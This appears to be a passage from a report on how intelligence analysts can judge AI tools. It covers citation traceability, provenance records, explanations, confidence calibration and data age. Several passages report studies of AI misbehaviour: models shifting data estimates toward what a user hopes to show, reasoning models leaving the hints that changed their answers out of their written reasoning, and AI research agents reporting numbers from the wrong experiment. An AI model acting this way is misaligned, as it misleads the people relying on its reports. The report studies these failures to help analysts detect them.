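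The AI group gave better answers but was not more confident in them. Nitzl and colleagues had expected greater confidence and suspect that time pressure lowered it, since participants in both groups may have felt they had left useful articles unread. The result may not reflect poor calibration, because participants rated their confidence given the quality of the information available, and both groups had the same articles. The ratings also don't measure trust in deepCOM, because a person can trust a search tool and still think the reports it searches are poor.

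Two trick questions come closer to a test of reliance. One was which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other was what signs there were of a conventional explosion without poison gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing", but the AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. The AI group did better on average than the control group on all but one of the 21 factual questions, so it can't have done worse on both of these. But an average doesn't show how many of the 14 copied the search's mistakes. Calculating an overreliance rate would require comparing each participant's answer with what the search returned.

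The participants reacted to mistakes they could see. Three had planned to use the name tags to find relevant articles but gave up after noticing errors, such as people tagged as places. The search tool's wrong answers were harder to notice because they read like its right ones and also came with references.

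## Traceability: following a claim back to its evidence

A reference shows an analyst where to look, but whether it improves her judgement depends on whether she checks the source and what it contains. US intelligence agencies had rules about references well before they had software that could draft a report, and those rules are a useful standard for judging the references the software provides.

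### What a human author must show

In 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Congress responded with a 2004 law, which the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) describes as the origin of today's rules. The law required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to appoint someone to ensure that finished products are timely and objective. The first tradecraft standard in ODNI's *ICD 203* requires a product to properly describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods. A companion directive from 2015, ICD 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), gives the details.

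Under ICD 206, an analyst adds a numbered endnote whenever she cites a source directly, or whenever a judgment, an alternative hypothesis or a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote gives the source's originator, date and classification, and an identifier that lets a reader retrieve it. She should cite the most original source in a form fit for analysis. For example, she should cite the report of an intercepted call when she can, rather than another agency's summary of that report.

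She also has to help the reader judge the source. A source descriptor is a short note on a source's quality, which may cover bias, possible deception, how the source had access to the information, and whether that information is current. A source summary statement assesses all the sources together, including which matter most to the key judgments and which conflict. ODNI strongly encourages this statement but does not require it.

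The endnotes cite only the sources the analysis depends on. Analysts should avoid exhaustive lists and may not add references just to show how widely they searched. A reader who checks every endnote may therefore never learn that the analyst discounted a contrary report, unless the summary statement mentions it.

An analyst uses an endnote to state that her judgment depended on a source. She may be wrong about that, but she formed the judgment herself, and a colleague can ask her about it.

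### When software is the source or the author

In December 2024 ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard on citing open-source and commercial information. It includes instructions for citing AI-generated reporting and AI services, according to Federal News Network. According to a practitioners' guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source whose reliability the reader must be able to assess. For a language model, the relevant details include the version and the prompt. For a program that identifies objects in images, they include its accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. If a commercial provider did not originate its data, the citation should also identify who did and what the provider changed. In its *IC Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), ODNI likewise tells agencies to make reasonable efforts to find the original source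 of such data.

These details describe the tool but do not show where it found a particular claim. Suppose a drafting program writes that a brigade moved twelve launchers to its northern garrison in March. An analyst could not tell from a note giving the model's name and prompt whether the figure of twelve came from an intercept, a news agency or nowhere. The software would have to provide the equivalent of an ICD 206 endnote for each claim. Because the directive favours the most original source, an analyst who takes the claim from a machine-written summary should presumably open the intercept report and cite that instead.

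### How a language model comes to cite

Most systems that answer questions with references use some form of cited generation:

1. A program splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It converts the analyst's question in the same way and retrieves the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.
3. It gives the language model the question and the retrieved passages, each with a label, and instructs the model to answer from them and put a label after each claim.
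4. The model writes the answer, including the labels, and the program turns each label into a link.

The model generates the labels as part of its text, not from a log of which passage influenced which sentence. It might take the number twelve from its training data and then add the label of a passage about the same brigade. Other systems write the answer first and then search for a passage that resembles each sentence, so their links record only a resemblance. A machine's endnote can therefore look exactly like an analyst's without being evidence that the claim depended on the source.

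The source may also change after the model uses it. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends linking to the version the AI used, or at least indicating that the source has changed. ICD 206 has a similar rule for human authors, whose agencies must normally keep a record of changeable or short-lived sources for at least a year.

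A link is more useful if it opens at the right passage, because checking then takes less time. Suppose that checking a claim would save an analyst 12 minutes on average, as with the desert flags. She should skip the check if the link opens a forty-page report and she needs 20 minutes to find the passage, but she should check if the link opens at the passage and she can read it in one minute.

### Four ways a citation can fail

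The claim about the launchers could have a link and still be unsafe to use, for any of four reasons.

| What is wrong | Example | How the analyst could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The report number matches no report | Open the link |
| The source does not support the claim | The report describes twelve trucks | Read the passage and compare |
| The source supports the claim but is unreliable | The report repeats a boast by the brigade's commander | Find out who the source is and how he knew |
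| The software left out contrary evidence | An image from the same week shows the launchers at their old base | Search the collection again |

Invented sources are mainly a problem when a model cites from memory. In cited generation, the program can reject any label that does not match a passage it retrieved. A working link rules out only one of the four failures, but an analyst who has heard mostly about invented references may take it as a sign that the claim is sound.

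Lack of support is harder to prevent. Researchers measure it with citation recall, the share of sentences that their citations fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines in which citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The figure for SmartBook, the report-drafting tool from the same year, was about 69 percent. Both figures are too old to show how often today's tools fail, but they do show that a system can cite real documents that often don't fully support what it writes.

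A link to an unreliable source helps only if the analyst can also see the source descriptor. Cited generation can separate a claim from that descriptor. If a program splits an informant's report into passages, his claim may be in one passage and the paragraph about his motives in another, which the model may never receive.

Omissions are the most common problem in SmartBook's summaries and the hardest to find by following links, because a summary has no link to a report it leaves out. For example, an image report that describes the old base without naming the brigade may rank too low for the program to retrieve it. The resulting summary could then mislead even if every sentence had a correct citation.

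Software can at least show which material it has not used. *Efficiency with Rigor! A Trustworthy LLM-powered Workflow for Qualitative Data Analysis* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) presents MindCoder, a tool built for researchers who analyse interviews. It maps its results back onto the original text so that users can see which parts it has missed. This is practical for two short interviews. With forty thousand reports, nearly all would be unused, most of them rightly, and the analyst would still have to search those for the few that mattered.

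### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, examines one kind of unsupported claim. They used papers from a public benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, in which nine AI agents each tried to write follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The agents ran their own computer experiments and submitted their working files with their papers. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. It found mismatches between the paper and the work far more often than overt cheating, which was rare. For example, one paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

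To find out what was wrong with the numbers, human annotators examined 256 of them from 18 submissions. They set aside 45 that were settings rather than results, or that the software had extracted wrongly. They traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 had no source in the files. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 81 percent of unsupported numbers were actual results attributed to the wrong experiment, measure or run. The same adjustment suggests that roughly a quarter to a third of all the numbers lacked support.

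One paper reported an error rate that was actually the standard deviation from another run. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken. In an intelligence report with the same fault, the figure given for launchers at a garrison might actually be the number of launchers at a different garrison, or the number of trucks at the same one.

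The obvious test is to search the files for the number. It fails because a large file contains so many numbers that a false one will often match something. There are only 1,000 possible three-decimal values from 0.000 to 0.999. If a file holds 2,000 unrelated values spread evenly over that range, the chance that a particular value appears by accident is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this by altering numbers slightly so that they were certainly wrong, and 88 percent of the altered numbers still matched something. This is less of a problem with a one-page cable, but "twelve" could easily appear several times in a long report on a brigade's equipment.

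They therefore built a program that also compares words. C is the set of words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the label and file name of a matching entry:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

The top line counts the words the two have in common, and the bottom line penalises long, general labels that would overlap with almost anything. The program certifies a number if its best match scores at least 0.12 and beats the best matches for slightly altered versions of the number. One paper gave a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749, which passed with a score of 0.38 because the files held 0.87487 under nearly the same name. Another gave a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the files, but the program did not certify it because the best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11.

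The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the passage from the paper and the three best matches, and asked it to judge each number. Treating each method as if it were an analyst deciding what to accept gives these figures for the 211 numbers:

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% | 6 points |
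| Word-matching program | 49% | 13% | 36 points |
| Language model | 95% | 36% | 59 points |

The language model is best at telling traceable numbers from unsupported ones, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them real numbers from the wrong source. It accepted about 72 more traceable numbers than the word-matching program, and 12 more unsupported ones. On this sample, the word-matching program is the better choice only if accepting an unsupported number is more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a traceable one. Using both methods works well. Both accepted 52 of the numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, and 51 of those were traceable.

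A number that the program does not certify may still be correct. Most of the uncertified numbers were traceable, including 57 percent of those in a sample that the researchers had held back for testing. The reliability of a certified number still depends on the experiment that produced it.

The samples are small and come from a single benchmark. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, five labels changed, all to "wrong source". The study may therefore slightly undercount misplaced numbers.

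Spot checks of the most prominent figures may also make a report look more reliable than it is. The AI judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria to each paper, and it rated the agent opus-5.5 almost as highly as the second-best agent. The word-matching program certified only 14 percent of opus-5.5's numbers, compared with 76 percent for astra-6, the best-rated agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesise that opus-5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly but was less careful with the rest. An analyst who follows only the links in the key judgments could overrate a report in the same way.

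### Recording the evidence as the work happens

Checking citations afterwards means guessing where a claim came from. Each program can instead record its inputs as it uses them. Friedman, Rye and colleagues (2020) built a system that does this, described in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis*. It uses a provenance graph, a network that connects each conclusion to everything that went into it.

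The graph uses PROV-O, a standard vocabulary with three main classes. Entities are things such as documents and claims. Activities are operations that use or produce entities, such as finding the names in a text. Agents are the people, programs or organisations responsible. Friedman and colleagues added a second vocabulary, DIVE, for judgments about the items in the graph. Analysts and programs can use it to record how confident they are in an item, whether one item is evidence for or against another, which of two items they prefer, and whether a set of items fits together. Two analysts can record different judgments of the same document.

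Their demonstration uses a fictional case in which three lines of evidence place a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, in the United States. One analyst has given a news article a confidence of 0.1. The other two figures below are invented for illustration.

| Source | Operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position signal broadcast by the ship | Location inference → claim | 0.8 |
| Shipping news article | Name recognition → pattern matching → claim | 0.1 |
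| Social media post | Name recognition → pattern matching → claim | 0.5 |

Confidence passes forward along the arrows. Suppose, for simplicity, that each operation leaves it unchanged. Where the three lines meet at the claim, the system combines their confidence values by taking the minimum, the average or the maximum, whichever the user chooses. Users can also switch off a source or an operation to see how that affects the claim.

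| What the analyst switches off | Lines left | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| News article | 2 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Ship's signal | 2 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Name recognition | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ship's signal and name recognition | 0 | – | – | – |

To work this out, the system stores each set of items that would be enough on its own to support the claim. One set contains the ship's signal and the location inference. Another contains the article, name recognition and pattern matching, and the third contains the post and the same two operations. The claim has support as long as at least one set is complete. An analyst who doubts the ship's signal, because a crew can falsify it, can switch it off and see that the claim still has support. If she also switches off the name recognition software, no support is left. Three endnotes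 would have listed the three sources but not shown that two of them depended on the same software. Endnotes might also not show that two articles had copied the same original.

The combined scores are less convincing. Switching off the news article raises the average from 0.47 to 0.65, even though the article supports the claim, and weak support should not normally count against a conclusion. Suppose instead that each figure is the chance that one line of evidence is sound, and that the three fail independently. The chance that at least one is sound is then

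1 − (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.91

Friedman and colleagues mention that more advanced methods could give extra credit for corroboration in this way. But 0.91 is probably too high here, because an error in the name recognition software could undermine two lines of evidence at once. Switching items off seems more useful than any of the scores, because it tests whether the claim still holds without those items and needs no arbitrary rule for combining numbers.

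The system depends on every program keeping a sound and complete log at the right level of detail. Friedman and colleagues warn that if any program does not, the results may become unusable or even misleading. Their demonstration treats each operation as a single step. If a language model wrote a summary from ten passages, such a graph would show that the model received all ten, but not which of them, if any, the number of launchers came from. They presented user testing as a next step, so the paper offers no evidence that analysts make better decisions with the graph.

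### Making room for contrary evidence

Endnotes mostly record what supports a claim, but a tool can also show what counts against it. *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis* (Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes CISpaces, a research prototype, designed with professional analysts, that connects hypotheses, arguments and evidence. CISpaces also records the provenance of information and can combine reports from members of the public.

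The arguments in CISpaces follow common patterns of reasoning whose conclusions hold unless something defeats them. For example, an informant was at the garrison and says that the launchers left, so they presumably left. An analyst might question whether he could see them from where he stood, which would weaken the step from his report to the conclusion. A satellite image showing the launchers at the same garrison a day later would count against the conclusion itself. The software works out which arguments can be accepted together and presents those sets as plausible hypotheses. If someone has found the contrary image, it therefore stays visible in the analysis.

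Toniolo and colleagues had intelligence analysts evaluate CISpaces using the Technology Acceptance Model, a method for studying whether people find a technology useful and intend to adopt it. The responses suggested that the analysts would adopt the tool for their daily work, even though they compared the prototype with the finished software they already used. Their main criticism was that it did not fit their organisations' formats for importing information and exporting reports.

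The evaluation supports the claim that analysts found the tool useful, but not the researchers' broader conclusion that their methods improve analysts' performance. To test whether the tool helps analysts reject false hypotheses, the researchers would need cases where they knew the correct answer.

### Whether anyone opens the links

People who use AI chat systems mostly ignore the references. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study that recorded how often participants hovered over or clicked on references. ChatGPT's users did so most often, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. Satisfaction remained high, even for systems such as Qwen whose references were less accurate. Click rates probably understate how often people check claims, since the preview that appears on hovering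 may contain enough to judge them, but the hover rates were also low.

In another experiment, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least one. People reported less trust in answers whose citations they had checked. When the citations they checked were random, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). So people who checked an irrelevant citation seem, rightly, to have given the answer no extra credit for it. However, participants chose which citations to check, so doubt may have led them to check, rather than checking having lowered their trust.

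People who analyse text for a living may also find a link reassuring without using it. Gao and colleagues asked 12 people, from novices to experts in analysing interviews, to try MindCoder and a commercial tool, spending about 25 minutes on a task with each. Seven or eight of the 12 rated each tool trustworthy. In the interviews, they inferred trustworthiness from other qualities and did not describe assessing it directly. One trusted MindCoder more because it gave richer information. Another trusted both tools because she could see how their results corresponded to the transcripts. A third found MindCoder's explanations of its choices very useful to have, but said he probably wouldn't read them all when short of time.

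Eight practitioners whom Gao and colleagues interviewed before building MindCoder wanted the software to check its text against the original, so that they could concentrate on interpretation. This is sensible for quotations, because a program can compare the words exactly. It is riskier for deciding whether a source supports a claim, given how many misplaced numbers Claude Opus 5.5 accepted.

The participants in these studies were not intelligence analysts and had little to lose from a wrong answer, so skipping the check may often have been reasonable. Analysts have more at stake, but those who tested SmartBook also checked less as they became used to it.

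A link to evidence helps an analyst tell a right claim from a wrong one only if someone opens it, but she doesn't need to open every link. Checking a random sample can help her estimate how reliable the tool is. Assuming she recognises every unsupported claim she checks, a sample of ten gives her about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one if three in ten of the tool's claims lack support. If only one in fifty lacks support, she will find none in a sample that size about 82 percent of the time.

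## Access to methods and what explanations do to reliance

Some outputs, such as estimates of a ship's cargo, have no source an analyst can open, so she needs to know something about the method to judge them. When a system flags a launcher in an image, she can open the image, but knowing the method helps her decide which of a thousand images to open.

### Four things an agency can disclose

An agency can tell an analyst about a system's purpose, process and performance, which are Lee and See's three bases of trust. It can also show her the system's confidence in the output she is reading. The details in this table are invented.

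| Disclosure | Example for the launcher detector | What an analyst without machine-learning training can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Its designers wanted it to miss as few launchers as possible | Expect false alarms, and treat a flag as a reason to look |
| Process | It learned from labelled images, nearly all of them of deserts | Ask whether her own images look like those |
| Performance | In a test on 2,000 winter images, 60 of every 100 flags were right | Estimate the chance that a flag is right, if her images resemble the test images |
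| Confidence | 0.62 for this flag | Decide which flags to open first, if past confidence figures matched how often the detector was right |

One sentence is enough to tell analysts what a piece of software is designed to do, and they need no training to understand it. The junior watchstander off Virginia would probably have reported the air threat differently if someone had explained that the software was set to miss nothing.

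Process is harder to disclose usefully. A developer could hand over every number inside a neural network, the kind of program behind most image recognition, and the analyst would learn nothing from them. But *AI and Senior Managers*, a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, warns that people who get no explanation fill the gap with their own beliefs, hunches and expectations. In its example, a person playing the video game Pong watches the ball cross the screen, while an AI player calculates where the ball will end up and ignores its path. An analyst who expects a detector to work as she does could assume that it had recognised a launch tube when it had responded to a nearby garage.

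### Fitting the explanation to the analyst

In CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, Baber, McCormick and Apperley (2021) treat explanation as the way two parties reach common ground, and argue that the parties must agree on which features of a situation matter and why. They describe three levels of relevance. A "cluster" is a group of features that usually occur together, such as long vehicles, tall garages and wide turning areas. A "belief" is a reason for the cluster, for example that crews keep missiles there. A "policy" justifies the belief and connects it to an action, such as reporting the site as a missile base.

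A detector can at most output a cluster. CREST's guide for managers points out that an algorithm has no belief about why its results arise. The analyst supplies that belief herself, and the model may not support it.

Baber and colleagues recommend that explanations cover the relevant causes and features, suit the recipient, let her take part, and help her act where necessary. The Alan Turing Institute gave similar advice in its 2022 report *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*. According to UKAuthority, the institute found that technical explanations of machine learning tend to focus on the mathematics, and it recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. A data scientist might need to know how the developers trained the detector, for example, while an analyst needs to know that it confuses launchers with fuel trucks. The institute also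 wanted analysts to help test models and their displays.

She also has to defend her conclusion to other people. Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, interviewed six experienced defence intelligence analysts about memorable tasks. The analysts relied on colleagues to challenge their hypotheses, and kept a trail back to the original reporting. Citing a model's score of 0.62 would do little to answer such a challenge. Hepenstal and colleagues add that analysts learn what is normal in their subject by reading reports. A tool that extracts the names and places could therefore erode the knowledge they need to challenge its output.

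One kind of explanation shows how a result would change if the input were different, and it needs no mathematics. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021) describes a loan applicant who asks what would have happened if his outgoings had been lower. An analyst could likewise take an image in which a detector has flagged a vehicle, cover the garage, and run the detector again. If its confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the flag depends heavily on the garage, and she should look closely at the vehicle.

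Simplified explanations of a model's behaviour can mislead. Developers often use a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the result. CREST's *AI and System Developers* notes that users find these maps intuitive, but that their understanding of a system may not match what it does. A highlighted vehicle could reassure an analyst even though the detector would highlight a fuel truck in the same way. Developers can also build a simpler model that imitates the complicated one around a single case, but CREST warns that the simpler model may not hold for other cases.

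An explanation also takes time to read. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) suggests that explanations can directly affect decisions when people have enough time to review them. An analyst with ten minutes before a briefing may get more from a plain warning that the detector does badly in snow than from an explanation.

### What explained advice did for professionals

The best evidence from intelligence professionals comes from experiments that Stephen Hood of NGA ran during a fellowship at the National Intelligence University and reported in *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023). In one, he asked 75 analysts with a background in imagery to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images. Two imagery analysts had already agreed on the correct counts.

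Each participant also received a count from what Hood described as an AI agent. Some saw only the number. Others saw a table of results from six statistical models, and Hood had shown them how to find the best model by looking for the lowest values on two measures of fit. There was no AI; Hood invented the output and drew each recommended count at random from a range centred on the correct count. The recommendations were therefore right on average across the whole group, but any one could be far from the correct answer.

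Among the 47 people who finished, those who saw the table had an average error of 3.9, about a third lower than the 6.1 among those who saw only the number (p = 0.03).

In the next experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA counted the errors in written passages. All of them learned about both formats, but only half could choose which one to receive. Most of those with a choice preferred the simple format. These were the average errors:

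| | No choice of format | Choice of format |
|---|---|---|
| Simple advice | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Explained advice | 3.0 | 3.5 |

People who had to take the simple advice did worst. The other three groups made similar numbers of errors, so being able to choose seems to have helped about as much as receiving the explanation.

Hood made up the explanations along with the advice, so they contained no information about whether a particular recommendation was good and can't have shown people when to follow it. Participants also didn't follow explained advice significantly more closely. The distance between their answers and the recommendations, which Hood used to measure actual reliance, did not differ significantly between formats in either experiment (p = 0.26 and p = 0.78). He suggests that people worked harder on the task. If so, a convincing explanation of bad advice might have helped just as much.

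Many participants also dropped out. In the editing experiment, 55 of the 62 people with a choice finished, compared with 28 of the 62 without one, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their accuracy. If the least motivated people left, though, those who stayed without a choice should have done unusually well, which would have hidden some of the benefit of choosing.

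Participants' stated reliance on the AI did not match their behaviour. In the editing experiment, those who could choose their format rated their reliance at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for those who could not, but they followed the advice no more closely. Stated reliance also differed between simple and explained advice, though the difference was clear only in this experiment. Hood's monograph describes people as reporting more reliance on explained advice in its key findings, but less in its results section. In either case, a questionnaire would have suggested a change in behaviour that Hood did not find.

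Hood also ran two experiments with 103 and 157 online workers, who played film executives deciding which films to make. An AI agent gave them advice in words ("likely") or as a percentage. Hood used a rigged test to make some participants feel expert and others feel inexpert. When the format changed between the practice round and the real one, people who felt inexpert accepted more of the advice. They accepted an average of 4.9 recommendations instead of 3.8 in the first experiment, which was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and 4.5 instead of 3.9 in the second. People who felt expert hardly changed. Hood paid participants for matching majority opinion, so the experiments can't show whether accepting more advice was a mistake. They suggest that an unfamiliar display can increase reliance without adding any information, which could affect analysts who move between computers on different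 shifts.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Even when an explanation changes how hard people work, they still need to know how often the tool is right. An accuracy figure is useful only if the analyst knows the test conditions. For example, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in snow. Developers have had more than two years to improve the software, so an analyst should not apply these figures to the current version.

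The choice of test images can change the reported detection rate of the same software. Suppose a detector finds 70 percent of tanks in clear conditions and 30 percent in snow. The developer can report 70 percent if none of the tanks in the test are in snow, 60 percent if a quarter are, and 50 percent if half are. An analyst studying images of northern Europe in January needs the separate figure for snow.

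She also needs to know what the developer counted. "60 percent accurate" could mean that the detector finds 60 of every 100 real tanks, or that 60 of every 100 flags are right. The two figures can be far apart, as they were in the earlier calculation with rare launchers. For a figure to be usable, the developer therefore has to report the object, the measure, the sensor and image quality, the terrain and weather, the share of scenes containing the object, the software version and the test date. The developer should also give the confidence threshold, because a detector finds more tanks at a lower threshold but usually raises more false alarms.

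### Confidence in a single output

Even a well-documented accuracy figure describes a group of outputs as a whole. A confidence display can help an analyst choose between individual flags if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs shown with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time.

Meyers, Murry and colleagues report in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* that standard image classifiers tend to give high confidence whether or not they are right, even for objects unlike anything in their training data. Developers can reduce the problem by including unfamiliar images in training and changing how the program scores its own errors.

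Meyers and colleagues studied how people reacted to the two kinds of model by assigning 130 online workers to monitor either a standard classifier or a calibrated one as it sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, participants had 15 seconds to review 15 pictures, and the model had misclassified about three of them. A green border meant confidence of at least 80 percent, and a yellow border meant less. Participants began with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up in the wrong category.

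Participants then described the model in their own words. Compared with those who had the standard model, those with the calibrated one mentioned more than four times as often that it was accurate when its confidence was high, and called it unreliable about half as often. Meyers and colleagues also cite related experiments by Alarcon and colleagues, in which people with a calibrated model performed better and decided faster.

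With every border green, a participant has one second for each picture. If the model instead puts yellow borders on four pictures, including all three of the wrong ones, she can accept the rest and spend nearly four seconds on each yellow one. The border shows which outputs are likely to be wrong, which Hood's explanations could not do.

The participants were not analysts, and comments are weaker evidence than decisions. The study also left out unfamiliar objects, which calibrated models are specifically designed to handle. An unfamiliar object, such as an adversary's new vehicle, would be a harder test than a familiar one, such as a dog.

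The 80 percent threshold would not suit every analyst either. Under the earlier assumptions about launcher flags, the analyst should check any flag with less than about a 94 percent chance of being right. A flag with 85 percent confidence would have a green border even though it was worth checking. An agency should therefore show the number as well, or set the colours according to how serious a mistake would be.

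### When a language model explains itself

A language model can write an explanation for almost any answer, which makes its explanations hard to evaluate. The model generates text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. If an analyst asks why it concluded that the launchers had moved, it generates a plausible reason in the same way, and it does not have to consult a record of the calculations behind the original answer. It can also write a fluent account of "its" reasoning for an answer that somebody else wrote and pasted into the conversation.

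Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time. An analyst reading the reasoning would usually not have learned what had changed the answer. Later models may disclose more, but fluent reasoning alone is not evidence that they do.

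Allen and Peterson (2026) found in *Intelligence Without Integrity* that language models analyzing data changed their estimates when the user mentioned a preferred result. Allen and Peterson did not record whether the models' reports acknowledged that preference. But a methods section that listed only the data and the statistical technique would have left out something that affected the result.

The written reasoning can still be useful as an argument. If it cites a satellite image as evidence that a garrison was empty, the analyst can open the image and judge whether it supports that conclusion. Her check is valid even if the model produced its answer some other way. But she should not trust the reasoning as an account of how the model produced its answer, as she might trust a colleague's explanation of how he reached a judgment.

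### Asking the question another way

Allen and Peterson's experiment also suggests a check that requires no access to the model's workings. An analyst can ask the same question in different ways and see whether the conclusion changes.

They created records of hospital prices before and after a merger, so they knew the correct answer. By the end of the period, prices had risen by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of about 4.2 percent. A sound analysis that averaged all the departments over the whole period after the merger would find a rise of about 2 percent, because the increases were gradual.

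Fourteen models from four companies analysed the data. In the neutral version of the request, the user asked them to determine whether hospitals raised prices after a merger. In the second version, the user wanted to show that hospitals did raise prices, and in the third, that they did not. Allen and Peterson ran most versions 30 times and repeated the exercise with the hospitals relabelled as shops, which gave 2,160 answers in total.

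They measured the effect of the request for a negative result as

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate

If a model estimates a 2 percent rise after the neutral request and 0.5 percent when the user wants to show no rise, its compliance is 0.75. A model whose estimate stays the same scores zero. The models that were most accurate after the neutral request often changed their estimates most under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reduced their estimates sharply. An agency that chooses a model for its accuracy on neutral questions could therefore get one that is especially sensitive to what its analysts hope to find.

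One weakness of the measure is that a model that always finds no effect would score zero and look perfectly stable while being wrong every time. One could also object that "I want to show" asks the assistant to argue a case, and that a helpful assistant should do so. Allen and Peterson reply that a model could present the findings sympathetically without changing its estimates. That seems right for intelligence work, where an analyst needs to know how strong the evidence is even when she asks for the case for one side.

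For the launchers, she could proceed as follows:

1. Ask several times, in separate conversations, whether the launchers left the northern garrison in March.
2. Give the model the same reports, but add that she wants to show that they left.
3. Do it again, adding that she wants to show that they stayed.
4. Compare the conclusions and the evidence cited for them.

Repeating the neutral question matters because a model's answers vary by chance. If the launchers left in half of the answers and stayed in the other half, the conclusion was unstable before the analyst mentioned any preference. She should also ask the neutral question before stating her own hypothesis, because starting with "find evidence that the launchers left" may get her a more confident version of what she already thought.

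Failing the rephrasing check is more informative than passing it. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's conclusions are right, and that 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones stay the same when the analyst rephrases her question. A conclusion that stays the same then has about an 86 percent chance of being right, while one that changes has a 50 percent chance. These rates are invented, and an agency would have to measure the real ones. Wrong conclusions can stay the same because the model may rely on the same false report however she asks.

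### Secrecy and commercial ownership

Agencies and companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An adversary who learned that a detector fails in snow or depends on the shape of garages would know where to hide launchers. A company may not want to reveal its training data or the design of a model that was expensive to build.

But analysts need less information about a model than engineers do. Agencies already conceal an informant's name while describing his access and reliability to readers. They could similarly classify a detector's error rates in snow and still show them to the cleared analysts who use it. A company can also disclose a model's purpose and let an agency test it without handing over the design. The agency can then measure the model's performance on its own images, and its analysts can cover the garage or rephrase the question to see whether the output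 changes.

Someone with greater access could inspect the rest. CETaS, a research centre at the Turing Institute, produced *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of how to communicate AI-enriched intelligence, for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ. According to Tsolova's (2024) summary, it recommends a formal accreditation programme to ensure that AI systems used in intelligence analysis meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and have a record of their biases and how developers dealt with them. Individual organisations would then use their own accredited process to assess whether a system suited a particular problem. Assessors could record some of the results on a scorecard such as MAST, discussed later.

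Under this arrangement, an analyst who can't examine the training data may not foresee how a detector will behave in a new region. Outside testing may also miss a failure that inspecting the design would reveal. And if a company updates its model after accreditation, the test results may no longer apply. The National Academies warn that people will struggle to keep an accurate understanding of systems whose capabilities change as they learn, so contracts should require new tests and notice of changes.

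An accreditation badge could also reassure an analyst without helping her decide which flags to trust, because the same badge would appear on a correct flag in a desert image and a false one in a snow image. The badge would be more useful if it listed the conditions in which the detector had passed, because she could then see that snow was not among them.

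## Recency: the age of the data behind a product

The date on a product is usually a poor guide to the age of the facts in it. A detector that has passed every test an agency sets can still mislead an analyst if she runs it on a five-year-old picture, and so can a drafting program that cites every source correctly if those sources are old.

### The dates behind one sentence

Suppose a program drafts a report today containing the sentence "The northern garrison houses twelve launchers." At least six dates affect how current that claim is.

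| Date | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The launchers arrived | March 2019 |
| Observation | A satellite photographed them | April 2019 |
| Last verification | Somebody last checked the record against evidence | June 2021 |
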